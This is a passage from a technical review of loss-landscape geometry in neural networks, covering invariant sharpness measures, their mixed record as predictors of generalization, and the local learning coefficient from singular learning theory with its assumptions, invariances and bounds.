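With λ = 1, this is 0.67 at (1, 1) and 0.99 at (10, 0.1). When λ is very large, it is close to the raw trace divided by λ. *Monge SAM* (Jacobsen and Arvanitidis, 2025) describes similar damping in Fisher SAM, a training method that searches the Fisher ball for the worst nearby loss. In practice, Fisher SAM replaces 1/fᵢ, the inverse of each diagonal entry, with 1/(1 + ηfᵢ). The paper's alternative metric, I + ∇L∇Lᵀ, always has an inverse, but it is Euclidean wherever the gradient is zero, so at a minimum it gives raw sharpness again.

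Dropping the null directions of G instead of damping them preserves the invariance, but if the model fits the true distribution exactly, the trace of G⁻¹H is just the number of non-degenerate directions. The model's probabilities sum to 1 for any weights, and differentiating that sum twice shows that G equals the average of −∇²log p over outputs drawn from the model. The Hessian H of the population loss is the average of the same quantity over outputs drawn from the true distribution. When the two distributions are the same, H = G, so G⁻¹H has eigenvalue 1 in every direction that remains. The trace is therefore 1 for the two-weight network, and it does not depend on how the loss behaves along the degenerate directions.

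Real networks don't fit their training data exactly, and programs estimate only part of G. The June 2026 paper uses the diagonal of G with damping. It reports that its estimate changes somewhat when the layers are rescaled, and attributes this to the diagonal approximation. But rescaling layers multiplies Hᵢᵢ and Gᵢᵢ by the same factor, so their ratio would not change without damping. The diagonal approximation does fail for symmetries that mix weights, such as those in attention. On the MNIST digit dataset, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the Fisher measure about 185-fold, but the measure stayed close to 500 times the raw trace, so the correction barely changed the models' ranking.

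The measure was a good predictor on MNIST and a weaker one on CIFAR-10. Of the four CIFAR-10 runs, the one with the largest learning rate had both the lowest Fisher sharpness and the lowest accuracy, 60.9% compared with 80.7% for the best run. The paper attributes this to unstable training. It also gives a generalization bound to connect flatness with performance, but the printed bound decreases as sharpness increases, which is the opposite of what the text claims.

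### Treating symmetric copies as one point

A quotient space merges all the symmetric copies of a network into a single point. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (*Hide & Seek*, 2025) use one to handle the full symmetry of attention. They choose a metric that gives corresponding steps from symmetric copies the same length, and they ignore movement along the symmetry itself. They define geodesic sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance, following geodesics (the curved equivalents of straight lines) instead of straight lines in the original weights. Approximating the geodesics to first order gives the existing adaptive measures, and the higher-order terms account for the curvature that symmetry introduces.

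For networks with one hidden layer, Dong and Cheng obtain a smooth quotient only at points where every direction that leaves the function unchanged to first order comes from a known symmetry. This condition excludes networks with an inactive hidden unit or with two units whose weights point the same way. An overparameterized network may well have both.

The quotient also needs a metric. The Fisher metric is a natural candidate because movement along a symmetry has zero Fisher length. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* uses the Euclidean metric of the original weights to choose one direction for each change of function. This choice doesn't reintroduce the problem with damping, because adding a step of zero Fisher length to a direction doesn't change its Fisher length. But under the Fisher metric on the quotient, a model that fits exactly still has curvature 1 in every non-degenerate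 direction.

Another option is to choose one copy to represent each function. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studies an idealized learner that minimizes both sharpness and weight norm, and argues that the combination is more robust because rescalings that reduce one often increase the other. In the two-weight network, however, the sharpness and the squared norm are both a² + b², so rescaling changes them together and their sum is far from invariant. The minimum of the sum over all the copies is still well defined, as it is for raw sharpness.

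### Invariant measures that disagree

Suppose the correct output of the two-weight network is y times its input, so that the minima satisfy ab = y. Each corrected measure is still constant along the curve of minima, but changing y affects the measures differently.

| Measure at a minimum | (1, 1), y = 1 | (10, 0.1), y = 1 | Any minimum with y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest raw eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 | 6 or more |
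| Largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Relative flatness κ of either layer | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Fisher trace, null direction dropped | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fisher trace, damping λ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.86 or more |

Tripling the slope makes the network nine times sharper by two of the measures and no sharper by the Fisher trace. Invariance is not enough to choose between these measures, because it only requires that networks computing the same function get the same value. How the value should vary between functions has to be chosen separately.

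Andriushchenko and colleagues show how much the choice of sharpness measure can matter in networks whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, where each coefficient βᵢ is a product uᵢvᵢ of two weights. If the perturbation of each weight scales with the square root of the ratio of its size to its partner's, average-case sharpness is proportional to the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case sharpness to the largest |βᵢ|. Neither changes when uᵢ and vᵢ are rescaled in a way that preserves their product. The sum is a good guide to generalization when the true coefficients are mostly zero, and the largest coefficient is more suitable when they are all of similar size. Standard adaptive sharpness, which scales perturbations with |w|, gives squared coefficients instead.

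They then trained 200 of these networks on a problem with 200 inputs, 90% of which had a true coefficient of zero. The rank correlation between the appropriate measure and test loss was about 0.8. Rank correlation is the share of model pairs that two quantities put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average-case and worst-case measures sometimes ranked the networks in nearly opposite orders. In general, these measures can differ widely because, as *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* notes, the largest eigenvalue lies between the trace divided by the number of weights and the trace itself, a millionfold range for a network with a million weights.

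### Tests on ImageNet, CLIP and BERT

Most early support for sharpness as a predictor came from small convolutional networks trained on small image datasets. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger models, comparing only models with the same architecture and training examples. They asked whether sharpness correlates with test error and, as a weaker test, whether the flattest models have low test error.

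The first group tested was 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different amounts of regularization, whose test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. When the output scores were not normalized, the flattest models tended to have the highest error. The next group was 72 image classifiers based on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. It consisted of the base model and 71 versions fine-tuned with different settings. Sharpness did not identify the best of these on ImageNet, and the flatter models did consistently worse on three altered versions of the dataset. The flatter models had been fine-tuned with larger learning rates, which probably damaged the features learned in pretraining.

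The third group was 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. They performed almost identically on the standard test set, but on one harder set their error ranged from 45% to 95%. The correlation between error and sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

Da Silva and colleagues suggest that adaptive sharpness fails on transformers because it misses most of attention's symmetry. They report that geodesic sharpness correlates with generalization in large vision transformers and language models more strongly than any earlier measure they know of. That result supports their explanation, but the explanation can't account for failures on networks without attention, such as ResNets. Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept only models with at most 1% training error so that the slope would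 not dominate the measurement. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the ResNets, the two correlations they highlight were 0.30 and −0.36. Sharpness correlated more consistently with the learning rate than with test error.

*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another measure, citing its strong correlation with generalization. Miyagawa proves that flatness on the quotient space limits how quickly the output can change with the input, which gives a bound on generalization under further assumptions about the data. But even a correct bound may rank models badly. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite the VC dimension, a classical measure of capacity that appears in bounds but typically correlates negatively with generalization in practice.

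### Sharper models that do better

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, compared training methods using ten random seeds. For each seed, every method started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order. One of the methods was sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which lowers the loss at the worst point near the current weights. They measured sharpness with relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, which multiplies by the Fisher matrix instead of inverting it and so has no trouble with null directions. The averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

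| Training method | Test accuracy | Training minus test accuracy, in points | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0% | 28.1 | 0.032 | 34.6 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 27.9 | 0.065 | 59.8 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 20.6 | 0.107 | 75.1 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 10.4 | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 6.9 | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The models with the highest test accuracy were more than 100 times sharper than the plain ones by both measures. Part of this difference may come from how closely the models fit the training data. The plain models reached about 100% training accuracy, while those trained with augmentation and SAM reached about 98%. The derivatives of the cross-entropy loss shrink towards zero as a classifier becomes confident, so a closer fit can make a model look flatter. Models trained with SAM alone also reached about 100% training accuracy.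 They were still sharper than the plain models and more accurate on test data, but their κ was only about twice as large.

There were exceptions. On TinyImageNet, a harder image dataset, SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% while lowering the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.479 to 0.427. Weight decay on CIFAR-10 made the models sharper with no significant gain in accuracy. Mason-Williams and colleagues found no range of sharpness that was best across architectures and datasets.

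They propose that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. In a simpler experiment, a small network separated two rings of points. Moving the rings closer together increased both measures, although every network still classified all the training and test points correctly. Randomizing labels also increased both measures, but those networks did worse on new points. A high value alone therefore doesn't show whether the network has memorized noise or the correct boundary is tight.

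### Which hyperparameter changed

An average correlation can hide such differences. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 while varying the optimizer, learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay. They computed more than 40 measures from the original data and checked how well each predicted the drop in accuracy on corrupted or perturbed versions of the test images. Their sharpness measures include the raw top eigenvalue and worst-case measures, so the benchmark tests prediction rather than the benefit of invariance.

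To find local failures, they compared pairs of configurations that differed in exactly one hyperparameter and recorded how often a measure ranked the two in the wrong order. A measure might rank models correctly when the learning rate changes and wrongly when weight decay changes, and still have a good average. Several families of measures were useful for some of these changes, but none was reliable for all. Measures that predicted performance well on clean test images did not necessarily do so on altered ones.

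Nakai and colleagues used each measure to try to pick, from a set of models, the one with the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the altered images. Some sharpness measures were among the best individual measures at this task, though the ranking of the families depended on the architecture. A model can have a small gap because it does poorly on both, so a measure that succeeds at this task may not pick the most accurate model. The comparison also included only models with very low training loss, and the group had not fixed that cutoff in advance. Anyone using sharpness to choose between two models should first test the measure on models that differ in the same way.

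## When does the local learning coefficient exist, and what leaves it unchanged?

All the corrected versions of sharpness depend on a rule for measuring distance. The local learning coefficient (LLC) avoids much of this dependence because it measures only the rate at which the low-loss volume shrinks as the tolerance decreases, not the size of that volume.

### The exponent of a volume

Let w* have the lowest loss in some ball around it. Lau and colleagues define the LLC through the form that V(ε), the volume of the part of the ball with loss within ε of L(w*), takes as ε goes to zero:

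V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1).

Here the LLC λ is a positive rational number, c is a positive constant, and the multiplicity m is a positive whole number. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, write the same exponent as the limit of log(V(aε)/V(ε))/log a, for any fixed a between 0 and 1. The ratio cancels c, and the ratio of the logarithmic factors tends to 1, leaving only λ.

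For the loss w₁² + w₂², the low-loss set is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes, and its low-loss set is a cross with thin arms. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, a point belongs to this set if |w₁| < √ε/w₂². Integrating over w₂ gives an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε. The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = ¼. When ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the disc's area shrinks by the same factor, but the cross's area shrinks only about tenfold.

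In both examples m is 1. For w₁²w₂², the same integration gives 4√ε + 2√ε·log(1/ε), so λ = ½ and m = 2. The logarithm appears because the two weights have the same exponent.

### Why there is an exponent at all

The guarantee that V(ε) follows a power law comes from resolution of singularities, a theorem in algebraic geometry that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory by applying the theorem to statistical models whose best parameters are degenerate.

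The theorem covers analytic functions, which equal their own power series near every point. For any such loss there is a change of variables w = g(u) that turns the excess loss into a product of powers. On each of several coordinate patches,

L(g(u)) − L(w*) = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d)  and  |det g′(u)| = b(u) · |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|,

where b is positive and the k's and h's are whole numbers, possibly zero. The second formula gives the factor by which the change of variables stretches volume.

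In these variables one can handle each coordinate separately. If the loss is u^(2k) and the stretching factor is u^h, the low-loss volume is the integral of u^h from 0 to ε^(1/(2k)), which is proportional to ε^((h+1)/(2k)). Each coordinate with a non-zero k therefore gives a candidate exponent (h+1)/(2k). The smallest candidate over all the patches is λ, because the volume with the smallest exponent shrinks most slowly as ε goes to 0 and eventually dominates. Since h and k are whole numbers, λ is rational. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch whose candidate equals λ.

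The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is already a product, with candidate exponents ½ and ¼. The loss w₁² + w₂² becomes the product u₁²(1 + u₂²) after substituting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂, with stretching factor |u₁|. The factor 1 + u₂² is never zero and affects only the constant, so the exponent is (1+1)/2 = 1, as before.

Mathematicians call λ the real log canonical threshold. A suitable change of variables exists, but *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) describes computing one as "notoriously difficult and generally impractical". Exact values of λ are available for only a few families of models.

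### The coefficient of log n

The exponent also has a statistical meaning. The free energy of a region B around w* is

Fₙ(B) = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

where the integral runs over B and φ is the prior density. A region with lower free energy has more posterior probability. Under conditions discussed below,

Fₙ(B) = nLₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded.

A rough argument explains the λ log n and log log n terms. If we factor exp(−nLₙ(w*)) out of the integral, only parameters whose excess loss is below about 1/n contribute much to what remains. Their volume is V(1/n) ≈ c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1), and taking its negative logarithm gives both terms.

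When the minimum is a quadratic bowl in d dimensions, λ is d/2 and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that penalizes a model for its number of parameters. For degenerate models, 2λ replaces the parameter count. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an online introduction to Watanabe's theory, therefore calls 2λ the effective dimension.

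The formula describes a trade-off between fit and degeneracy. Suppose one region has a loss 0.001 lower than another, but its λ is higher by 5. Ignoring the smaller terms, the posterior favours the more degenerate region until 0.001n exceeds 5 log n, which happens at about 55,000 examples. After that it favours the region with the better fit.

### What the theorems assume

Lau and colleagues collect the conditions for these results in their appendices. They stress that the technical ones are sufficient rather than necessary.

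| Condition | Where it matters | Do trained networks meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| w* minimizes the population loss within the ball | Volume law | At best approximately |
| The loss is analytic in the weights | Volume law | Yes with tanh, GELU or swish units, no with ReLU |
| Relatively finite variance | Free-energy formula | Unclear for real data |
| The prior is positive at w* | Value of λ in the free-energy formula | Yes for a Gaussian prior |
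| The ball contains no more degenerate minimizer | Whether λ belongs to w* | Usually unknown |

The first condition fails on a slope, because everything downhill counts as low-loss and V(ε) tends to a positive constant instead of zero. Training also lowers the training loss Lₙ, whereas the LLC is a property of the population loss L, as Hitchcock and Hoogland point out. The two losses can have different exponents. For example, in linear regression with 100 weights, 20 examples and an input distribution that varies in all 100 directions, the population loss curves upward in every direction, so λ = 50. The training loss is flat in at least 80 directions, so its exponent is at most 10. Letting ε go to zero on a fixed dataset would therefore give the wrong exponent, whereas in the free-energy formula the dataset grows as the tolerance 1/n shrinks. Lau and colleagues still evaluated their estimator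 at trained weights, and saw no ill effect in deep linear networks, where they could compare it with exact values.

The volume law can fail when the loss is smooth but not analytic. The function exp(−1/w²), set to zero at w = 0, is infinitely differentiable and has its minimum there. Its low-loss interval has length 2/√(log(1/ε)), which shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε, so the law fails. Muta and Imaizumi (2026) note in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* that tanh, sigmoid and GELU units are analytic but ReLU units are not.

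ReLU violates analyticity less severely than exp(−1/w²) does. A finite dataset divides the parameter space of a ReLU network into finitely many regions, according to which units are active for which examples. Polynomial inequalities define these regions, and the usual losses are analytic within each one, so resolution of singularities still applies. Each region touching w* therefore has an exponent, and the smallest of these is the exponent for the whole ball. This argument covers only the training loss, because the population loss averages over infinitely many possible inputs. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) treats the population loss for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It divides the input space by which units are active and expresses λ as a sum of values for linear networks.

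Relatively finite variance requires that all the minimizers in the ball make the same predictions, and that the mean of r be at least some fixed positive multiple of the mean of r², where r is the log-likelihood ratio between the best predictions and those at w. The first requirement matters because if two minimizers predict differently, their training losses typically differ by about 1/√n by chance, so nLₙ differs by about √n, which is much larger than λ log n when n is large. Both requirements hold if the model can represent the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether the condition is reasonable for real data. The volume law holds without it, so a real network could have a well-defined volume exponent that is not the coefficient of log n.

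The condition on the prior causes the least trouble. Aoyagi proves that weighting the volume by a positive, continuous prior changes c but not λ or m, because near w* the prior lies between two positive constants. A prior that vanishes at w* does change λ. For example, with loss w² and a prior proportional to w², λ rises from ½ to 3/2. The Gaussian penalty in a local posterior is positive everywhere, so it meets the condition, although its strength raises separate problems.

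### How large the ball may be

The condition about other minimizers is easy to miss, but it can change the answer. Consider a network that multiplies its input by x once and by y twice. If the correct output is always zero, the squared error is proportional to

L(x,y) = x²y⁴.

Every point on either axis is a minimum and gives the zero function. Around the minimum (0, b), with b positive, a ball of radius less than b contains no points where y is zero. There y⁴ stays between two positive constants, so the loss behaves like x² and λ = ½. A ball of radius greater than b also includes part of the x-axis, near which the loss behaves like y⁴ and the volume shrinks only as ε^(1/4). That part dominates for small ε, so the larger ball gives λ = ¼ around the same point.

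In general, a region's exponent is the smallest of the local exponents at its minimizers, as *Programs as Singularities* (2025) states for the whole parameter space. Lau and colleagues require w* to be at least as degenerate as every other minimizer in the ball, which rules out the larger ball here. Muta and Imaizumi instead let the radius go to zero and prove that the exponent stops changing once the radius is small enough. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) also shrinks the ball, in a version of the theory for agents that learn from reward. Both approaches give ½ at (0, b).

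The LLC at a point is therefore well defined, but it can jump between neighbouring points. In this example it is ¼ at b = 0 and ½ at b = 0.000000001. The safe radius here is b, but the proof that a safe radius exists gives no practical way to find it for a large network. In a box that extends 1 to either side of (0, b) and a distance r < b above and below it, the low-loss area for small ε is about 4r√ε/(b² − r²). The constant c therefore grows without limit as r approaches b, even though the exponent stays at ½ until r reaches b.

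The example also shows that λ can differ between parameters that compute the same function. The points (0, 1) and (1, 0) both compute the zero function, but λ is ½ at the first and ¼ at the second. Muta and Imaizumi give a larger case, a product of two matrices that maps 3 inputs to 10 outputs through 2 hidden units. They consider three settings of the matrices that compute the same map, and the LLC is 7 at two of them and 10.5 at the third.

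### Which changes of coordinates preserve λ

Lau and colleagues prove that λ is unchanged by any smooth map with a smooth inverse that preserves the loss. If φ is such a map, the low-loss volume after the change is

Ṽ(ε) = ∫ |det Dφ(w)| dw,

where the integral runs over the original low-loss set and Dφ is the matrix of derivatives of φ. Because φ has a smooth inverse, this determinant is never zero. On a small closed ball it therefore lies between two positive constants c₁ and c₂, and

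c₁V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c₂V(ε).

A factor that stays between two positive constants can change c but not the powers of ε and the logarithm, so λ and m stay the same. The map may also change the ball's shape, but this doesn't affect λ or m once the neighbourhood is small enough.

The proof requires only that corresponding points have equal loss, so it covers symmetries as well as changes of coordinates. In the two-weight network, λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although their sharpness differs. In the x²y⁴ example, no smooth invertible map that preserves the loss can take (0, 1) to (1, 0), because the exponents at those points differ.

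The volume itself has no such invariance at a fixed tolerance. If we draw a disc of radius 0.01 around each of the two points in the two-weight network, then for small ε the low-loss strip around (1, 1) has about seven times the area of the strip around (10, 0.1). The ratio stays near seven as ε shrinks, so it doesn't affect the exponent, but it does affect V(ε) reported at a chosen ε.

Invariance also fails if the inverse isn't smooth. Suppose we replace a weight w with the cube of a trainable number u. The map w = u³ is smooth and one-to-one, but its derivative 3u² is zero at u = 0, so there is no positive lower bound c₁. The loss w² becomes u⁶, and λ falls from ½ to 1/6. If we still measure volume in w, the factor 3u² enters the integral and the exponent is (2+1)/6 = ½ again. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) describes this step as absorbing the Jacobian,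 here 3u², into the amplitude that weights the integral.

So λ still depends on a convention, though a much weaker one than sharpness does. Two people will get the same λ, whichever metrics they use, as long as their coordinates are related by a smooth map with a smooth inverse.

### Low λ and simple functions

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) argues that the theory does not establish that networks with a low λ compute simple functions, although authors often suggest this by describing the LLC as a measure of complexity. Which functions a model tends to learn depends on its prior and on how its parameters map to functions, and Skalse argues that the theory abstracts away from both.

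Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that represents polynomials of degree up to four. Its five coefficients are products of one, two, three, four and five parameters. Skalse argues that, given one data point that many polynomials fit, λ is lowest at a needlessly complicated one. The calculation doesn't support this. If the loss counts only that data point, λ is ½ at every solution. If instead the data come from one particular polynomial, observed at enough inputs to identify it, each non-zero coefficient contributes ½ to λ. Each zero coefficient also contributes ½, because the square of a product of separate parameters has exponent ½. Aoyagi proves that the contributions add when the terms involve separate parameters, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial. At the most degenerate setting for each polynomial, the multiplicity is 11 for the constant polynomial 1 and 7 for x⁴, which slightly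 favours the simpler one.

Skalse's general point survives, and Lau and colleagues accept it. They offer a cleaner example with a single parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x,w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x),

where f₁ is a simple function such as the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the data come from f₁, the best setting is w = 1. The excess loss grows as the square of the distance from it, so λ = ½. If the data come from f₂, the best setting is w = 0, the excess loss grows as w¹⁶, and λ = 1/16. The lookup table has the lower coefficient, although any short description in ordinary terms would favour the identity.

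Lau and colleagues conclude that the LLC measures complexity relative to a model. The LLC is roughly the information needed to steer that model towards w*, which need not match the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Their example relies on the map v = w⁸, which is of the kind that the invariance proof excludes. With v as the parameter, the model is an ordinary weighted average of f₁ and f₂, and λ is ½ for both.

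The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow. In the discussion below the essay, Daniel Murfet, one of Lau's co-authors, thinks the theory is close to explaining how models with more parameters than data can do well on new data at all, but far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so. Skalse accepts that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but holds that this needs additional assumptions. Lau and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that a network's weights behave more like source code than like the tuning constant w in their example, so λ might carry some information about the function. In their experiments, they compare λ only between models that share a context, such as models that differ only in batch size.

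### Bounds on λ

Even when nobody can compute λ exactly, the Hessian limits it. Muta and Imaizumi prove that at any local minimum of an analytic population loss,

rank(H) ≤ 2λ.

Near the minimum, a smooth change of coordinates splits the excess loss into ‖u‖² + Res(v), where u has one coordinate for each non-zero eigenvalue of H and Res is a non-negative function of the remaining coordinates v. Adding Res can't enlarge the low-loss set, so as the loss threshold falls, the set's volume shrinks at least as fast as it would for ‖u‖² alone, whose exponent is rank(H)/2.

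The same split gives an upper bound. The remainder has zero gradient and zero Hessian at the minimum. It can't begin with a cubic term, because that would make it negative on one side, so it grows at most as fast as the fourth power of the distance. Each of the d − r flat directions then contributes at most ¼, where r is the rank, and

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

For a degenerate network this range can be very wide. Kühn and Rosenow's image classifier had 410,880 weights and about 900 strongly curved directions. In an analytic network of that size with exactly 900 non-zero eigenvalues, λ would lie between 450 and about 102,900. If the other eigenvalues were all positive, however small, λ would be exactly 205,440, half the number of weights.

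Muta and Imaizumi ran into this difficulty when they tested their bound. They set small GELU networks to compute the zero function in five different ways and estimated λ by sampling. The Hessian eigenvalues decayed gradually, which made the exact rank hard to determine. The estimated 2λ was roughly an upper limit on the number of large eigenvalues, and they suggest using it to decide which eigenvalues to treat as zero. But the theorem is about the exact λ and doesn't guarantee that the bound holds for an estimate made at one temperature. With ReLU units, which the theorem does not cover, the results did not clearly support the bound.

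They also derive a bound on the gap between population and training loss near a global minimum. The bound contains a term proportional to √(λ/n), which they take as theoretical support for the observation that solutions with lower λ do better on new data. In the proof, they first bound the model's local complexity using the Hessian rank, then replace the rank with 2λ. Since 2λ is never smaller than the rank, this replacement can only loosen the bound, so the result gives no reason to prefer λ to the Hessian rank as a predictor of performance on new data.

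*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives tighter upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and analytic units. ("Three-layer" counts the input and output as layers.) The bounds apply at certain settings where the network has more hidden units than it needs and the redundant units have zero weights. Kurumadani explains the formula as a shopping problem. The budget is the number of input weights on the redundant units, and the demand is the number of their output weights. Items are priced at the orders of the activation function's non-zero derivatives at zero, and the shopper buys the cheapest first, with fractions allowed. The bound on 2λ is the number of items bought plus the rank of the Fisher information matrix.

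For example, a network with one input, three tanh units and one output has six weights. When they are all zero and the correct output is zero, the Fisher rank is 0, and the budget and the demand are both 3. Only the odd derivatives of tanh are non-zero at zero, so successive items take 1, 3, 5 and so on from the budget. The budget covers the first item and two-thirds of the second, which gives 2λ ≤ 5/3, or λ ≤ 5/6. For one input and tanh units, the bound equals the exact value found in earlier work. The Hessian alone would only place λ between 0 and 1.5, and half the parameter count is 3. Swish has a non-zero second derivative at zero, so with swish units there is also an item that takes 2 from the budget, and the bound on λ rises to 1.

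With more inputs, the bound can be too high. For a network of linear units with d inputs, d hidden units and d outputs, where the correct output is zero, the bound is d²/2, but the exact value for even d is 3d²/8. Kurumadani's proof examines only some of the coordinate patches needed for a full resolution, and an unexamined patch may contain a smaller candidate for the coefficient.

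## Does the limiting exponent describe a network at scales that can be measured?

The exact LLC is defined in the limit as the loss tolerance ε goes to zero, but experiments use a positive ε and a finite dataset. Even a tiny term in the loss can make the exponent at that tolerance differ from the limit.

### A quartic with a small quadratic term

Take a single weight w with the loss

L(w) = w⁴ + δw², where δ = 0.001.

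Very close to zero, the quadratic term is larger, so the low-loss interval shrinks as ε^(1/2) and λ = ½. The two terms are equal at w² = 0.001, where each is 10⁻⁶. At losses well above 10⁻⁶, the quartic term dominates and the interval shrinks as ε^(1/4). The limit would be ¼ if δ were 0, but it is ½ for any positive δ.

A scale-dependent exponent covers both regimes:

λ(ε) = d log V / d log ε.

On a log-log plot of the volume V against the tolerance ε, the slope at ε approaches the LLC as ε goes to zero. For this loss, the slope is (w² + δ)/(4w² + 2δ), where w is the edge of the low-loss interval.

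| Tolerance ε | λ(ε) |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.251 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.262 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.362 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.495 |

The usual LLC estimator is nβ times the average excess loss. Leaving aside the localization penalty, this is exactly a weighted average of λ(ε) over tolerances ε. The weights are exp(−nβε)·V(ε), so tolerances around 1/(nβ) count most. With the common choice β = 1/log n, that tolerance is (log n)/n, which falls to 10⁻⁶ only at about 17 million examples. A perfect sampler would give an estimate of 0.26 for 60,000 examples, 0.37 for 17 million and 0.49 for 1.6 billion.

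An engineer whose compression method raises the loss by 0.001 should use the value near ¼, because the quadratic term hardly matters at that tolerance.

### Exact degeneracy and many weights

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob (2025) argues that the same problem affects whole networks. Vaintrob accepts that singular learning theory (SLT) becomes exact for a fixed network as n goes to infinity, but doubts that real networks come anywhere near that limit.

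Part of the argument is that degeneracy has to be exact. Among all loss functions, those with a degenerate minimum have measure zero, so almost any small change removes the degeneracy, as δ did above. Suppose a network uses sigmoid units to approximate a polynomial that would give a degenerate minimum if represented exactly. The approximation error slightly changes the loss, so the limiting exponent is probably that of an ordinary bowl, apart from the effect of symmetries built into the architecture.

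The theory also keeps the number of weights fixed while the number of examples, n, grows. Vaintrob says that, in the worst case, the n needed to guarantee the theory's prediction is exponential in some power of the number of weights. For realistic models, Vaintrob therefore calls the point that the theory is mathematically correct "true but boring". Vaintrob concedes that the worst-case bound is not decisive, since such bounds are often far too pessimistic in practice.

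A bowl with no degeneracy at all shows how much the number of weights can matter. Let it have a million weights and Hessian eigenvalues 1, ¼, 1/9 and so on, each 1/i². Every eigenvalue is positive, so λ is 500,000. With localization strength 1, a perfect sampler would return

½ Σ nβhᵢ/(nβhᵢ + 1),

where hᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue. For 60,000 examples and β = 1/log n, this is 58. A hundred times as much data raises it to 487, and it approaches 500,000 only when nβ is far above 10¹². At ordinary dataset sizes, the estimate mostly counts the directions that are steep enough to matter.

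Vaintrob recommends describing such measurements as heat capacities. In thermodynamics, the heat capacity is the rate at which average energy rises with temperature. Here the loss is the energy and 1/(nβ) is the temperature, so the heat capacity is (nβ)² times the variance of the loss. Strictly, only the variance-based estimator of the LLC is a heat capacity. The average-based estimator agrees with it where λ(ε) is constant, but not where the exponent is changing. In the quartic example at nβ = 10⁶, the average-based value is 0.37 and the heat capacity is 0.33. Comparing the two is therefore a quick check on whether the exponent has settled.

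### Modular addition and low-rank factorization

Vaintrob offers two cases in which the singular prediction fails. The first is modular addition, where a network learns to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by a prime p. Networks often memorize the training examples long before they generalize, a delay called grokking. The case relies on a mean-field analysis, which replaces the interactions among many neurons with their average effect. In that analysis, each neuron's input weights behave like an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and the outputs are approximately correct because errors average out across many neurons.

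The leading term of the free energy then comes from the spread of that distribution, which has a roughly fixed number of degrees of freedom per neuron, rather than from a single degenerate point. Its coefficient is a numerical integral that, unlike λ, need not be rational. According to Vaintrob, experiments confirm the predictions, which should hold until n is exponential in the number of neurons.

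This is good evidence that a different mechanism can produce the leading term at realistic n. It does not contradict the theorem about the limit, and no measurement could distinguish a rational coefficient from an irrational one. The mean-field description is also an approximation, as Vaintrob notes, and its leading term is most accurate for wide networks.

The second case is the factorization of a weight matrix W into a product of two thinner matrices, as in low-rank fine-tuning. The answer depends only on the singular values of W, which measure how strongly W stretches inputs along each of its main directions. If all but the first few were exactly zero, singular learning theory would give a useful prediction once n was much larger than the inverse square of the smallest non-zero singular value. But Vaintrob cites evidence that most singular values of real weight matrices roughly follow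 a power law in their index i, i^(−α), with α around 0.3 to 0.5.

A numerical example supports the objection. If a matrix has 1,000 singular values with α = 0.4 and all but the first 100 are set to zero, the discarded values account for 47% of the matrix's squared size. The simplified matrix would predict the right exponent only if the tolerance were both far below 0.0251, the square of the 100th value, and far above 0.0249, the square of the 101st, which is impossible. Moving the cutoff elsewhere in the tail doesn't help.

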